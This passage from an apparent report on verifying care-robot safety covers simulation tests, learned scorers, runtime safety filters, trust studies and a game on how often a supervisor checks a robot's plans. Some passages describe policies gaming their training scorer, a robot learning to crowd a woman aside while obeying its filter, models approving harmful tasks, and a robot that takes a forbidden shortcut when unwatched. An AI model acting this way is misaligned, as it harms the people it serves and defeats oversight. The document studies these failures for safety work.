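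Suppose an inspector nevertheless runs 300,000 simulated tasks and finds no harmful decision. If the world model reproduces only one in three of the harmful decisions that the real robot would make, her result rules out real rates above three in 100,000, rather than above one in 100,000. She cannot easily measure that fraction, because she would have to observe enough real harm to compare. One method, SureSim, runs a small number of trials both on the robot and in simulation, then adjusts the simulated result by the average difference. This can correct an average success rate, but if the paired trials contain no harmful decisions, they provide little information about how often the simulator misses one.

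### Who decides whether a trial went well?

A person, a rule or a model has to judge each of the 300,000 tasks. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 such scorers and compares their availability with their credibility. A scorer is more available when its verdicts take fewer resources and come earlier and more often. It is more credible when a high score reveals more about the task. The paper's main claim is that credibility falls as availability rises.

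| Who or what judges | Availability | How a high score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Low, because people are slow and expensive | People can be inconsistent or wrong |
| A written rule | High once the robot's state is known | The rule or the measurements may be wrong |
| A trained model | High, with a verdict possible at every moment | The model may misjudge unfamiliar scenes |
| The policy's own signals, such as its uncertainty | Highest, because the robot already computes them | A failure that looks familiar to the policy scores well |

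The claim describes a pattern in published research. Nobody has tested all the scorers on the same runs, and written rules fit the pattern less well than the others because they can be both rigorous and easy to apply. Most of the work comes earlier, when engineers write the rule and find a way to measure whatever it mentions. For example, software can read a cup's exact position in a simulator, but in a real kitchen it has to estimate the position from camera images.

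Trained models sometimes misjudge tasks that people judge easily. Wan and colleagues describe a study in which leading models that judge both text and images accepted a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. A scorer's accuracy depends on the kind of video it judges. In one evaluation, a scorer was eight percentage points less accurate on videos from a world model than on recordings of real robots doing the same tasks. Wan and colleagues examined 13 resources that researchers use to evaluate robots and scorers. For two of them, both based on world models, nobody had measured the scorer's errors on the kind of video it was judging.

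These errors change the number of trials an inspector needs. If a scorer notices only half of all harmful decisions, the inspector needs 600,000 clean tasks instead of 300,000 to support the same claim. A scorer that wrongly reports harm in one task out of 10,000 will raise about 30 false alarms over 300,000 tasks, while a robot at the limit would make about three harmful decisions. A person has to watch all 33 recordings to find out which show real harm. That is a sensible use of people's time, but it won't find the harmful decisions that the scorer missed.

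The problem is worse when developers have trained the robot to get high scores from the same scorer. A policy rewarded for high scores may learn behaviour that scores well without doing the job. Wan and colleagues recommend measuring the improvement again with a panel of scorers not used in training. If a policy's success rate rises from 60% to 90% according to the training scorer, but only from 60% to 66% according to the panel, the panel confirms a fifth of the gain. Researchers have measured this effect in language models, but Wan and colleagues found little research on how far a robot can be trained against a learned scorer before the score becomes meaningless. An inspector should therefore ask whether the scorer that passed the robot was also used to train it.

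### Scoring against a written rule

A rule in temporal logic, which model checkers use for yes-or-no answers, can also give a number. Wan and colleagues use the example of a robot whose gripper must close within 0.25 m of the table. If $d$ is the distance at which it closes, the score is

$$\text{margin} = 0.25 - d.$$

Closing at 0.1 m gives a margin of 0.15, and closing at 0.2 m gives 0.05. Both pass, but the first leaves more room for error. Closing at 0.3 m gives −0.05, which violates the rule. When a rule has to hold throughout a run, the run's margin is the smallest margin at any moment, so a single violation fails the run no matter how large the margin is the rest of the time.

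*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) uses such margins to test robots whose software the regulator cannot examine. The regulator writes the rules, watches the robot's behaviour and calculates the margin of every run for every rule. She reports the average margin, the worst margin and the average margin among the violations. The designer then retrains the robot, and the regulator tests it again.

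They tried this on a policy that drives in the video game *Mario Kart* and on one for a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3. The driving results come from 100 runs in one unchanging environment. In the table, more negative margins are worse, and margins can be compared only within the same rule.

| Rule | Runs that obeyed it before retraining | Runs that obeyed it after | Worst margin before | Worst margin after |
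|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep below the speed limit | 30% | 83% | −12 | −10 |
| Return to the track soon after leaving it | 8% | 99% | −19 | −19 |
| Wait to accelerate after a sharp turn | 87% | 95% | −2.14 | −2.14 |
| Avoid long, sharp turns | 9% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Reach the goal in time | 18% | 54% | −1.66 | −0.88 |
| Do not linger near an obstacle | 45% | 67% | −0.23 | −0.22 |

Results improved for every rule. Sakano and colleagues give the average gain as 43.8 percentage points, but the figures in the table average 39.5. The difference comes from the rule about sharp turns, for which they report a gain of 53 points although the rate rose by only 27, from 9% to 36%.

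The worst margins, however, barely changed for most rules. After retraining, the car returned to the track in time in 99 runs out of 100, but the remaining violation was as severe as any before. An inspector who has seen one failure in 100 independent runs can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 4.7%. If leaving the track could kill someone, she would want to know what caused that failure before relying on the 99 successes.

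A robot can also complete its task while breaking the rules. In 100 simulated runs, the retrained TurtleBot3 reached its goal 87 times but obeyed the rule about obstacles only 67 times. Wan and colleagues report that, across benchmarks that measure safety separately from success, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

ROVER works without access to the robot's software, so a regulator can use it when a manufacturer keeps its design secret or when the policy is a neural network that nobody can interpret. It has the same limits as other testing, and Sakano and colleagues do not try to cover every situation or find rare events. When they ran the TurtleBot3 in a real room, at half its speed, the retrained policy took a smoother path than the original but turned more often than it had in simulation. The regulator also has to turn her rules into formulas, a step that Sakano and colleagues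 acknowledge can be ambiguous. Their rules concern speeds, distances and times, whereas a rule against frightening a patient would need a scorer that could detect fear.

### Testing a robot's judgement

Some researchers test whether the model that directs a robot can recognise danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, by Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which contains 500,000 situations drawn from images of real scenes and from hospital reports of injuries. The best result came when the model received a "constitution", a list of written principles for its behaviour. Its alignment rate was then 84.3%, which means that roughly one judgement in six still disagreed with the benchmark.

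The second version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), has three parts. The first uses text to test whether a model understands how people get injured. The second uses images to test whether it stays within a particular robot's limits, such as the most weight it may lift. The third uses video of dangers as they develop. Other AI models wrote the scenarios and generated the images and videos, based on real injury reports and safety rules.

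*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, lists three weaknesses that this version exposed. Models understood danger better from text than from video. None reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot body. Small models that can run on the robot itself scored lower than large ones that run in a data centre. The third weakness matters for a care robot because a house may lose its internet connection when somebody needs help.

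*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. It is for robots in which one model plans the task and supervises a vision-language-action model that moves the body. The benchmark measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the company's latest planning model beat its predecessor and other leading models on two other benchmarks, which test following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. In a demonstration, the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and let it continue only after the person had left.

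A benchmark should measure whether a robot asks for help, because a robot that never asks will sometimes guess wrongly. It also needs plenty of cases in which the robot should do the job without asking, because a robot that always asked would be useless in a home.

A model that recognises physical hazards, such as a hot pan, can still treat people badly. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt et al., 2025) tested language models in two ways. It varied the description of a person, for example by nationality, religion or disability, and checked whether the model's decisions changed. It also asked the models whether various harmful tasks were acceptable and feasible for a robot. The models produced discriminatory answers, and every model approved at least one task that could seriously harm someone, such as taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch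 or cane. The models are now old, so these results do not show how current ones would answer. The tests are still worth repeating on any model that will direct a care robot, because neither a crash rate nor a list of physical hazards would reveal this kind of failure.

### What a pass establishes

If a model answers 299 independent benchmark questions correctly, an inspector can claim that it gets fewer than 1% of such questions wrong. She cannot convert that error rate into a rate of harm per task, because the benchmark's designers chose the questions for their difficulty or variety, not for how often they come up in a home. A robot whose model scores 84% on rare and difficult cases might be very safe or dangerous.

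A model may correctly answer that a robot should not touch a person's hand and still direct an arm that does, so testing its answers doesn't show that its movements are safe. Choromanski and colleagues point out that the earlier ASIMOV benchmarks ask a model to judge text, images or video, without any robot moving. Their red-block test could catch unsafe movements because the policy had to act, and each movement changed the situation it faced next. *LEASH* (2026), a paper about robots that run on general-purpose AI models, argues that earlier safety studies of such robots covered only limited scenarios, and it introduces a broader benchmark called RoboRisk.

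Developers restrict where their robots can be used even when the test scores are good. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which accompanies the planning model, reports significant gains on safety benchmarks but forbids using the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, including in healthcare, where a malfunction could foreseeably injure or kill someone. Under those terms, a manufacturer could not cite the model's scores to justify letting it decide when a patient gets her tablets.

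## What can be left to checks while the robot is working?

Proofs and tests describe a robot and its surroundings at one time. Suppose a care robot is verified in March. By October, the woman it looks after has started using a walking frame, her son has put a glass table in the living room, the robot's brakes have worn, and the manufacturer has sent out two software updates. The March results are still correct for the robot and home as they were then, but they don't account for these changes.

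In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018) write that certification often assumes that a system will meet a finite set of hazards, that engineers can identify them beforehand, and that the set will not change during the system's life. They warn that much of this may not be true of complex autonomous systems.

A check that runs during operation can use information that nobody had before deployment, such as where a person is standing now. It also only has to handle the robot's current situation, while a proof has to cover every situation in advance. But the check is software too, and it adds little if it has a bug, reacts too late or triggers a response that doesn't work. So somebody has to verify the check and the response before the robot is deployed, even if nobody can verify the rest of the robot.

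### A simple controller behind a capable one

One well-known way to do this is the Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* as a way to upgrade factory software without stopping the factory. The standard practice was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. Upgrading a minority of the copies had no effect because the rest outvoted them, and upgrading a majority made the whole system fail if the new version had a bug. Simplex instead lets controllers behave differently as long as they all meet the same requirements, and it separates safety requirements from performance requirements.

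The architecture usually has a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified controller, and a verified decision module that switches control between them. In a care robot, the capable controller might be a vision-language-action model, and the simple one might just apply the brakes.

The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller could take over there and keep the system safe from then on. A robot rolling at 1 m/s towards a staircase 10 cm away is not in a recoverable state, even though it has not had an accident yet. At every check, the module works out whether the capable controller could take the robot out of the recoverable states before the next check. If it could,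 the simple controller takes over immediately.

Suppose the robot can brake or accelerate at 1 m/s², and the module checks every 0.1 seconds. At 1 m/s, the worst thing the capable controller can do before the next check is to accelerate towards the stairs. The robot would then cover 0.105 m and reach 1.1 m/s. The distance it needs is

$$0.105 + \frac{1.1^2}{2 \times 1} = 0.71 \text{ m},$$

where the second term is the braking distance from 1.1 m/s. The module therefore switches if the stairs are less than 0.71 m away. This argument uses only the robot's speed, its brakes and the distance to the stairs, so it holds whatever the vision-language-action model does. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe this as separating capability from authority.

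The numbers used in the check must be right, though. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine moves, so that the original design no longer works. If worn brakes can slow the robot at only 0.5 m/s², it needs a metre to stop from 1 m/s. If the switch happened 0.71 m from the edge, the robot would go over it at about half a metre per second.

The module must also decide when to switch back. If it switches as soon as the danger has passed, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. Mehmood and colleagues require a larger safety margin for switching back than for taking over, so that the simple controller will not be needed again for at least a set number of steps. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a waiting time that lets the system settle first.

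Engineers disagree about how much they need to prove about the backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that verifies the backup, the monitor and the switching logic very thoroughly. Another school assumes nothing about the backup. While the machine is running, software calculates where the backup would take it and keeps the latest trajectory it found to be safe. Engineers then don't have to prove that the backup is safe in every state, but they do need evidence that the predictions are accurate and arrive in time.

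### Limiting speed near a person

Handing control to another controller is a drastic response when the robot is only moving a little too fast. A safety filter can instead adjust the proposed action. One way to design such a filter uses a control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define as a number $h$ that is positive when the system is safely inside its limits and zero at the edge. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

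$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. So $h$ may fall quickly when it is large, must fall more slowly as it shrinks, and may not fall at all when it reaches zero.

Suppose a robot has to stay at least 0.5 m from a person. If $d$ is the distance between them, then $h = d - 0.5$. While the person stands still, $h$ falls at the robot's approach speed $v$, so the rule becomes $v \le \alpha(d - 0.5)$. The table uses the simplest case, where $\alpha$ multiplies $h$ by 1 per second. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot's maximum approach speed is 1 m/s lower, because the limit applies to their combined speed.

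| Distance | Robot's limit if she stands still | Robot's limit if she walks towards it at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0 |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m/s | Must back away at 0.8 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | Must back away at 1.0 m/s |

In the method of Ames and colleagues, the filter chooses the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed. If the controller proposes approaching a stationary person at 0.8 m/s, the filter allows that speed at 1.5 m from the person but reduces it to 0.2 m/s at 0.7 m. A robot that starts at 1.5 m and always drives at the highest speed the filter permits will be 0.87 m away after one second and 0.64 m away after two, and it will never quite reach 0.5 m.

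Designers have to choose $\alpha$ to suit the brakes. With a multiplier of 1, a robot at 1.5 m that is driving at its speed limit has to brake at 1 m/s². A multiplier of 2 would allow 2 m/s at the same distance, but the robot would have to brake at 4 m/s².

The right-hand column of the table shows a more serious problem. Suppose the robot can reverse at only 0.5 m/s. When the woman walks towards it at 1 m/s, the robot can obey the rule only while she is at least a metre away. The definition of a control barrier function requires a permitted action in every state it covers, so $d - 0.5$ does not qualify for this robot if people may walk towards it that fast. A different formula would not help, because no robot can keep its distance from someone who keeps walking towards it faster than it can retreat. The designers could promise less, for example that the robot will have stopped before she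 reaches it.

Mehmood and colleagues split the responsibility for keeping a safe distance equally between two robots. Under the limits above, when the robots are 1.5 m apart, each could approach at 0.5 m/s, for a combined closing speed of 1.0 m/s. The proof depends on every robot following the same scheme, which a person will not do. If a robot left half the responsibility to a person walking toward it at 1 m/s, the gap would close at 1.5 m/s, above the 1.0 m/s limit at that distance.

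Measurement errors shift the whole limit. Suppose the robot's scanner reads 0.2 m too long. When the woman is 0.7 m away, the filter receives a reading of 0.9 m and allows 0.4 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s. The robot can then creep forward until the reading is almost 0.5 m and the real distance almost 0.3 m. Ames and colleagues note that if noise pushes a system past its limit, the rule drives it back, because a negative $h$ has to rise. This helps if a wheel slips and the scanner detects the result, but not if the scanner always reads too long, because the calculated $h$ then never becomes negative. Designers can add the largest likely error to the limit and make the robot stop at a reading of 0.7 m, but they need evidence of how large the error can be.

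### A second network as judge

A barrier function requires a formula for the danger, and nobody has one for "about to drop the cup". Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-VLA*, train a neural network to judge a vision-language-action model's movements before the robot makes them:

1. The vision-language-action model proposes the next five actions.
2. The judge receives them along with the instruction, the camera images and the state of the robot's body. It estimates the probability that the proposal is valid, and gives a score for how much it should help with the task.
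3. If the probability is at least 0.275, the robot carries out the actions. Otherwise, the model makes another proposal, up to a limit of five.
4. If the judge rejects them all, the robot carries out the one with the best score.

The training examples were about 1.28 million proposals from simulated robots that were learning by trial and error. To label them automatically, the researchers used another network to estimate whether each proposal had improved the robot's prospects, and they reduced this estimate if a failure such as a collision or a dropped object soon followed.

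On separate test data, the judge caught 98% of invalid proposals and wrongly rejected 4.9% of valid ones. The share of rejections that are correct depends on how common invalid proposals are. If they made up 5% of proposals, about the rate in the original data, the judge would catch 49 of the 50 invalid proposals in every 1,000 and reject about 47 of the 950 valid ones, so nearly half of its rejections would be mistakes.

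In 40,000 simulated runs, the judge raised the average success rate from 30.8% to 37.6%. Choosing at random among several proposals made little difference, which suggests the improvement came from the judging, not the extra proposals. On six tasks the model already did well, success rose from 86.5% to 90.7%. Sun and colleagues report no trials on a real robot.

Each check took 184 milliseconds. With the additional proposals, the average time per decision rose from 614 to 1,098 milliseconds. Sun and colleagues consider this fast enough for most of their tasks. But a person walking at 1 m/s covers more than a metre in that time, so a robot among people would also need a much faster check on its distance from them.

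Pre-VLA is better evidence about competence than about safety. Its judge mostly calls a movement "invalid" when it is likely to make the task fail, so a smooth handover of medicine to a child could count as valid. The judge is also switched off for the first 20 steps of each run. If it rejects all five proposals, the robot still carries out the best-scoring one, whereas a Simplex design would hand over to a verified controller. FEARL, which filters a network's actions only where its certificate does not apply, can at least compare each action with an explicit rule.

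### Watching the assumptions of a proof

A proof that a robot never gives a second dose after recording the first assumes that the robot's software records every dose. A monitor can check this assumption. Suppose the pillbox stands on a scale. If the software has recorded one dose since the box was filled, but the weight shows that two are missing, the monitor raises an alarm and the robot stops giving tablets until somebody has investigated. The proof about the program is still valid, but the alarm warns people that they can no longer rely on it to protect the patient.

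Fisher and colleagues propose that a robot carry two descriptions for this purpose. A "safety model", taken from the certification documents, records the limits within which the approval holds. A "self model" describes how each part of the robot should behave. For example, it may state that a sensor sends 20 updates a second. If the rate falls to 10, the robot's software can conclude that the sensor is faulty, notify an operator, change the task or rely on other sensors. A sensor that has lost its calibration and sends wrong readings at the right rate is often harder to detect. A description of what the data should look like may help, as may a second instrument such as the scale.

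Engineers have tried monitors on several of the robots that Farrell and colleagues review. In the study of the arm that catches space debris, researchers deliberately introduced faults, and the monitors could detect them. Farrell and colleagues also report that, in a simulated warehouse, a monitor checked whether a ceiling-mounted robot kept the required distance from a human worker.

Some assumptions can't be monitored. Zheng and colleagues explain that a property may depend on a hidden physical state, on future behaviour or on information unavailable during operation, or may take too long to calculate. The robot can weigh the pillbox, but it can't tell from the weight whether the pharmacist put the right tablets in it. Zheng and colleagues also want components to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, so that the rest of the software does not treat a guess as a fact.

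Engineers often have to set an alarm's threshold from test results. Zheng and colleagues stress that such a threshold provides evidence about how the system behaved in the tests, not a formal guarantee. The threshold also has to keep false alarms rare. A monitor that checks once a second for 16 hours a day makes 57,600 checks. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the family will hear roughly six a day and may well switch the monitor off.

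### When there is no good response

Checks during operation work best when the robot can detect the danger and has a safe way to respond. A robot in a narrow hallway with a wall behind it and a pan of hot soup in its gripper may have no safe response to a toddler running towards it. The best protection is to avoid that position, for instance by never carrying hot soup through the hallway when a child is in the house. If it happens anyway, the software has to choose among bad outcomes, so it needs a ranking of harms like the one in the consequence engine.

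**Stopping can be dangerous.** Farrell and colleagues call a system passively safe if it remains safe when it does nothing. A robot supporting a man's weight as he climbs out of the bath is not passively safe, because he may fall if it lets go and may be stuck if it freezes. Aircraft have the same problem. The backup in Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, is a set manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. Farrell and colleagues also describe a drone for inspecting mines that has to retrace its path and land if something fails. On the way it could hit equipment or, in the worst case, start a fire. The bath robot's backup might be to lower the man slowly onto a seat, which is much harder to verify than a brake because it requires working motors, a force sensor and the position of the seat.

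**A filter can stop the robot from being useful.** A robot that must always stay 0.5 m away from a woman cannot help her put on her cardigan. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that switching rules based on barrier functions become overcautious when the functions are restrictive. Designers could allow the robot to come closer when she wants help, with strict limits on speed and force. But the software would then have to recognise when she wants help, and if it wrongly concluded that she did, she would lose the protection of the 0.5 m rule.

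**Sensors don't measure some harms.** Limits on distance and force don't stop a robot from entering a bedroom without knocking. A monitor can check whether a knock came before the door opened, because software can record both events. It can't as easily check whether the woman inside was frightened. A trained model could estimate fear from her face, but it might be wrong if illness has changed her expressions. A button that makes the robot back away would be more direct, as long as she can reach it and remembers what it does.

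Other harms build up slowly. If the robot fetches everything she needs, every delivery may be safe and welcome, yet after six months she may be too weak to get up by herself. A monitor could count how often she stands up each day and alert a nurse if the number falls, but somebody would have to think of this risk before the robot arrives.

### What survives an update

Farrell and colleagues recommend designs that let engineers verify components separately, so that they do not have to repeat all the verification after a software update. According to Zheng and colleagues, engineers may not need to verify the complete system again if a new component meets the same assumptions and guarantees as the old one. The table applies this to a care robot with a verified backup controller and a distance filter.

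| What changes | Evidence that survives | Evidence to gather again |
|---|---|---|
| The learned policy | Proofs about the backup, the switching rule and the filter | Success rates, test records, how often the filter intervenes |
| The distance sensor | The speed limit for each true distance | The largest measurement error and the margins based on it |
| The brakes, or the weight the robot carries | Tests of how it interprets instructions | Stopping distances, recoverable states and the choice of $\alpha$ |
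| The required distance from people | Measurements of the brakes and sensors | Proofs that use the old distance, and trials with the people affected |

The first row assumes that the new policy doesn't change the other components and can't bypass them. Even then, the evidence that still applies may be less reassuring than before. For example, FEARL's certificate for its safety module covers any summary that a new controller could send, but the new controller may lead the robot more often into situations that the certificate doesn't cover.

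A change can look harmless because the data format stays the same. Suppose an update makes the vision software report the distance to the middle of a person's body instead of to the nearest part. The value is still in metres, but it is now perhaps 0.2 m longer than the distance the filter needs. Zheng and colleagues warn that changing what such a value represents can undermine several later claims at once.

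Test records are the hardest evidence to keep when the policy changes. If the manufacturer replaces the policy every 30 days, 100 robots doing 20 tasks a day complete only 60,000 tasks with each version. Even a record with no harmful decisions would then rule out only rates above about one in 20,000 tasks. The manufacturer can reuse the situations in which earlier versions failed, but it has to run each new version in them.

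A robot that keeps learning at home creates this problem continually. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) describes a system that retrains its neural controller during operation while a safe backup controller protects it. Proofs about the backup and the rule for switching between the two controllers can remain valid after each retraining because they do not depend on what the network has learned.

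Continued learning can also produce harms that the filter allows. Suppose the robot earns a reward for fast deliveries and learns that driving right up to the half-metre limit makes the woman step out of its way. The robot obeys the filter every time, and its records show that deliveries are getting faster.

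## Does people's trust show that a robot deserves it?

A person's trust in a robot is evidence that the robot is safe only if they would have trusted a worse robot less. A woman's family might take her trust in her robot as evidence that it is safe, since she sees more of it than any inspector does, but she may tell them she trusts it even though she has learned to step out of its way.

### Calibrated trust

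Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the robot's actual trustworthiness. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* calls the result misuse when people trust a robot too much and disuse when they trust it too little.

When people refuse to use a robot, it can be hard to tell whether they are being too cautious or sensible. In interviews for *Underground mine rescue robotic systems*, one participant said that even a 1% failure rate would be unacceptable. That seems too strict if the alternative is sending in people who fail more often, but rescue robots had a poor record in real disasters. At the Sago mine in 2006, one robot tangled its tether and lost power within the first 40 feet.

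Calibration is easier to judge when somebody knows how good the robot is. In the experiment in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a person counting medicines in a hospital chooses, for each delivery, whether to let a robot go alone or steer it herself. The researchers set the robot's success rate at 75%. As an invented example, suppose she succeeds 95% of the time when she steers, a successful delivery is worth 10, and the counting time she saves by not steering is worth 1. Letting the robot go alone is then worth 8.5 and steering is worth 9.5, so she should always steer. If the time is worth 3, letting it go alone is worth 10.5, so she should always do that. In neither case should she match the robot's success rate by letting it go alone 75% of the time. Calibrated trust means she estimates that rate correctly, but whether she should let the robot go alone also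 depends on how much the delivery and her time are worth.

### Following a robot through smoke

Paul Robinette and four colleagues ran the best-known test of whether trust follows performance, which they reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure:

1. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled it. With some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one.
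2. The volunteer closed the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article. Nobody had mentioned an emergency.
3. The researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.
4. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway through which the volunteer had come in.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot in the smoke. According to co-author Alan Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, 13 had seen it guide them efficiently and 13 had seen it take the roundabout route. Because both groups did the same thing, their behaviour was no evidence of how well the robot had performed. The sample is small, but all 13 people who saw the robot's mistake still followed it. That is enough to claim with 95% confidence that at least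 79% of similar people would follow a robot after watching it make this kind of mistake.

Sixteen more volunteers took part in variations. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room blocked by furniture. In *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (R&D World, 2016), Robinette said that of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. The often-repeated claim that everybody followed the robot is true only of the main experiment, so all five exceptions must have come from the variations, in which 11 of the 16 people followed it.

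The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure, but there are other explanations. The volunteers had seen the robot navigate badly, but it could still have had the right information about exits. The smoke was in the hallway they had used to come in, so trying another way out was not obviously foolish. According to Wagner's slides, participants also rated the emergency low for realism, and few noticed the exit sign. A person who doesn't believe there is a fire accepts little vulnerability by following a robot, and so may not be trusting it in the sense that matters here. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* mentions a study in which people obeyed a robot partly because they were enthusiastic about being in an experiment.

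Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, accepts that researchers cannot assume people will behave in real evacuations as they do in laboratory ones. Laboratory results also depend on the type of experiment. Georgia Tech notes that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in danger may increase trust, perhaps because frightened people are glad to hand over responsibility.

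### When people do notice mistakes

Later research has found the same deference elsewhere. In a study from Colin Holbrook's laboratory at UC Merced, which stages virtual fires with heat, smoke and the smell of burning, more than half of the participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. A robot sometimes disagreed with them at random, and participants reversed their judgements even though the disagreement contained no information about who was an enemy.

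In calmer tasks, trust often falls after an error. *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping* tested a wearable robotic device that helps people hold objects. Users' average trust rose from 69% before they put it on to 86% after they first used it, then fell significantly when it made grasping errors, even though users usually recovered without dropping anything. *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* reviews a study in which older adults liked a robot with a warm manner but still trusted it much less after it made a mistake with medication.

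These results do not directly contradict the evacuation experiment, because they concern what people reported about a robot, while that experiment measured what people did. The errors also occurred in the task that people were judging, so it was clearer what the errors implied. But reported trust can be erratic too. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust fell after a series of trials without errors and rose after a series with failures.

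*Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) reports that people who worked with a physical robot based their trust on its presence and on watching it directly, and played down its autonomy. People in the virtual version based their trust on results and described the robot as supportive. A manufacturer that measures trust only in virtual reality may therefore be measuring something different from the trust that will develop in the house.

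An inspector who wants to use trust ratings as evidence should first check whether they vary with the robot's quality. She could give one group the finished robot and another group a version with a known fault, then compare the ratings. If the ratings are the same, high ratings for the finished robot are evidence of how pleasant it is, but not of whether it is safe.

### The same choice by a person and by a robot

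People may also judge robots by a different standard than they judge humans. Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues tested this in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), with two online experiments and 316 participants. Participants read about a runaway train in a mine that would kill four miners unless it was switched to a track where it would kill one. The decision fell to a repairman in some versions and a repair robot in others. Participants expected the robot, more than the repairman, to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed it more than him for doing nothing. They blamed the repairman more for switching the train than for doing nothing, although they generally thought he was permitted to switch it.

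A 2016 follow-up by the same group found this difference when the picture showed a mechanical-looking robot, but not when it showed a humanoid one.

This complicates the obvious standard for a care robot, which is to do what a good human carer would do, because people might blame the robot for a choice they would excuse in the carer. Baum and colleagues predicted that people would not trust a hospital robot that left a dying patient to recharge so that it could save more patients later. Malle's results suggest that some people might expect a mechanical-looking robot to do that, though leaving a patient is not the same as switching a train.

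Surveys of blame can help a manufacturer predict how the public will react, but they don't establish which choice is right. Giving the robot a face, for example, seems unlikely to change which choice is right. Whoever sets the standard therefore has to state it for the specific decision the robot will make and justify it. They can then ask the people affected whether they accept this robot applying it.

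### How often to look

Reading a robot's plan or watching it work takes effort, so a supervisor has to decide how often to do either. *To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019) treats this as a game between the supervisor and the robot. The robot has to bring an employee a coffee and a parcel. It can carry both on one tray or make two trips along a long corridor. Some supervisors would object to the single tray because the coffee might spill on the parcel, and the robot does not know whether its supervisor would. The table gives the payoffs for a supervisor who objects.

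| | She checks the plan | She watches the work | She doesn't look |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tray: robot's payoff | −23.54 | −26.54 | −13.54 |
| One tray: her payoff | −1.84 | −9.50 | −20 |
| Two trips: robot's payoff | −17.80 | −17.80 | −17.80 |
| Two trips: her payoff | −0.95 | −8.00 | 0 |

The robot's payoffs include its effort and a penalty of 20 if the person stops it. Her payoffs include her effort, the inconvenience of stopping the robot, and a penalty of 20 if it carries out a plan she would have forbidden.

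If she never looks, the robot uses one tray. If she always looks, it makes two trips, and she would then be better off not looking. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so she should look at random, often enough that one tray is not worth the risk for the robot. Using one tray saves the robot 4.26 when she doesn't look and loses it 5.74 when she checks the plan. If she checks with probability $q$, the robot makes two trips when

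$$5.74\,q > 4.26\,(1-q), \quad \text{that is, when } q > 0.426.$$

Checking about 43% of plans costs her 0.40 per delivery on average, compared with 0.95 for checking them all. If she watched the work instead, watching about 33% of deliveries would be enough, because being stopped halfway is worse for the robot. But that would cost her about 2.6 per delivery, so checking plans is better in this example.

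The share of plans she must check depends on how much the robot gains by using one tray. If a longer corridor raised that gain by half, she would have to check 64% of plans. If making two trips were worse for the robot than being stopped, it would use one tray even if she checked every time. The 43% figure also holds only if the robot expects her to object to one tray. If it thinks she is equally likely to accept, a check lowers its payoff by only 0.74 on average, and she has to check 85% of plans.

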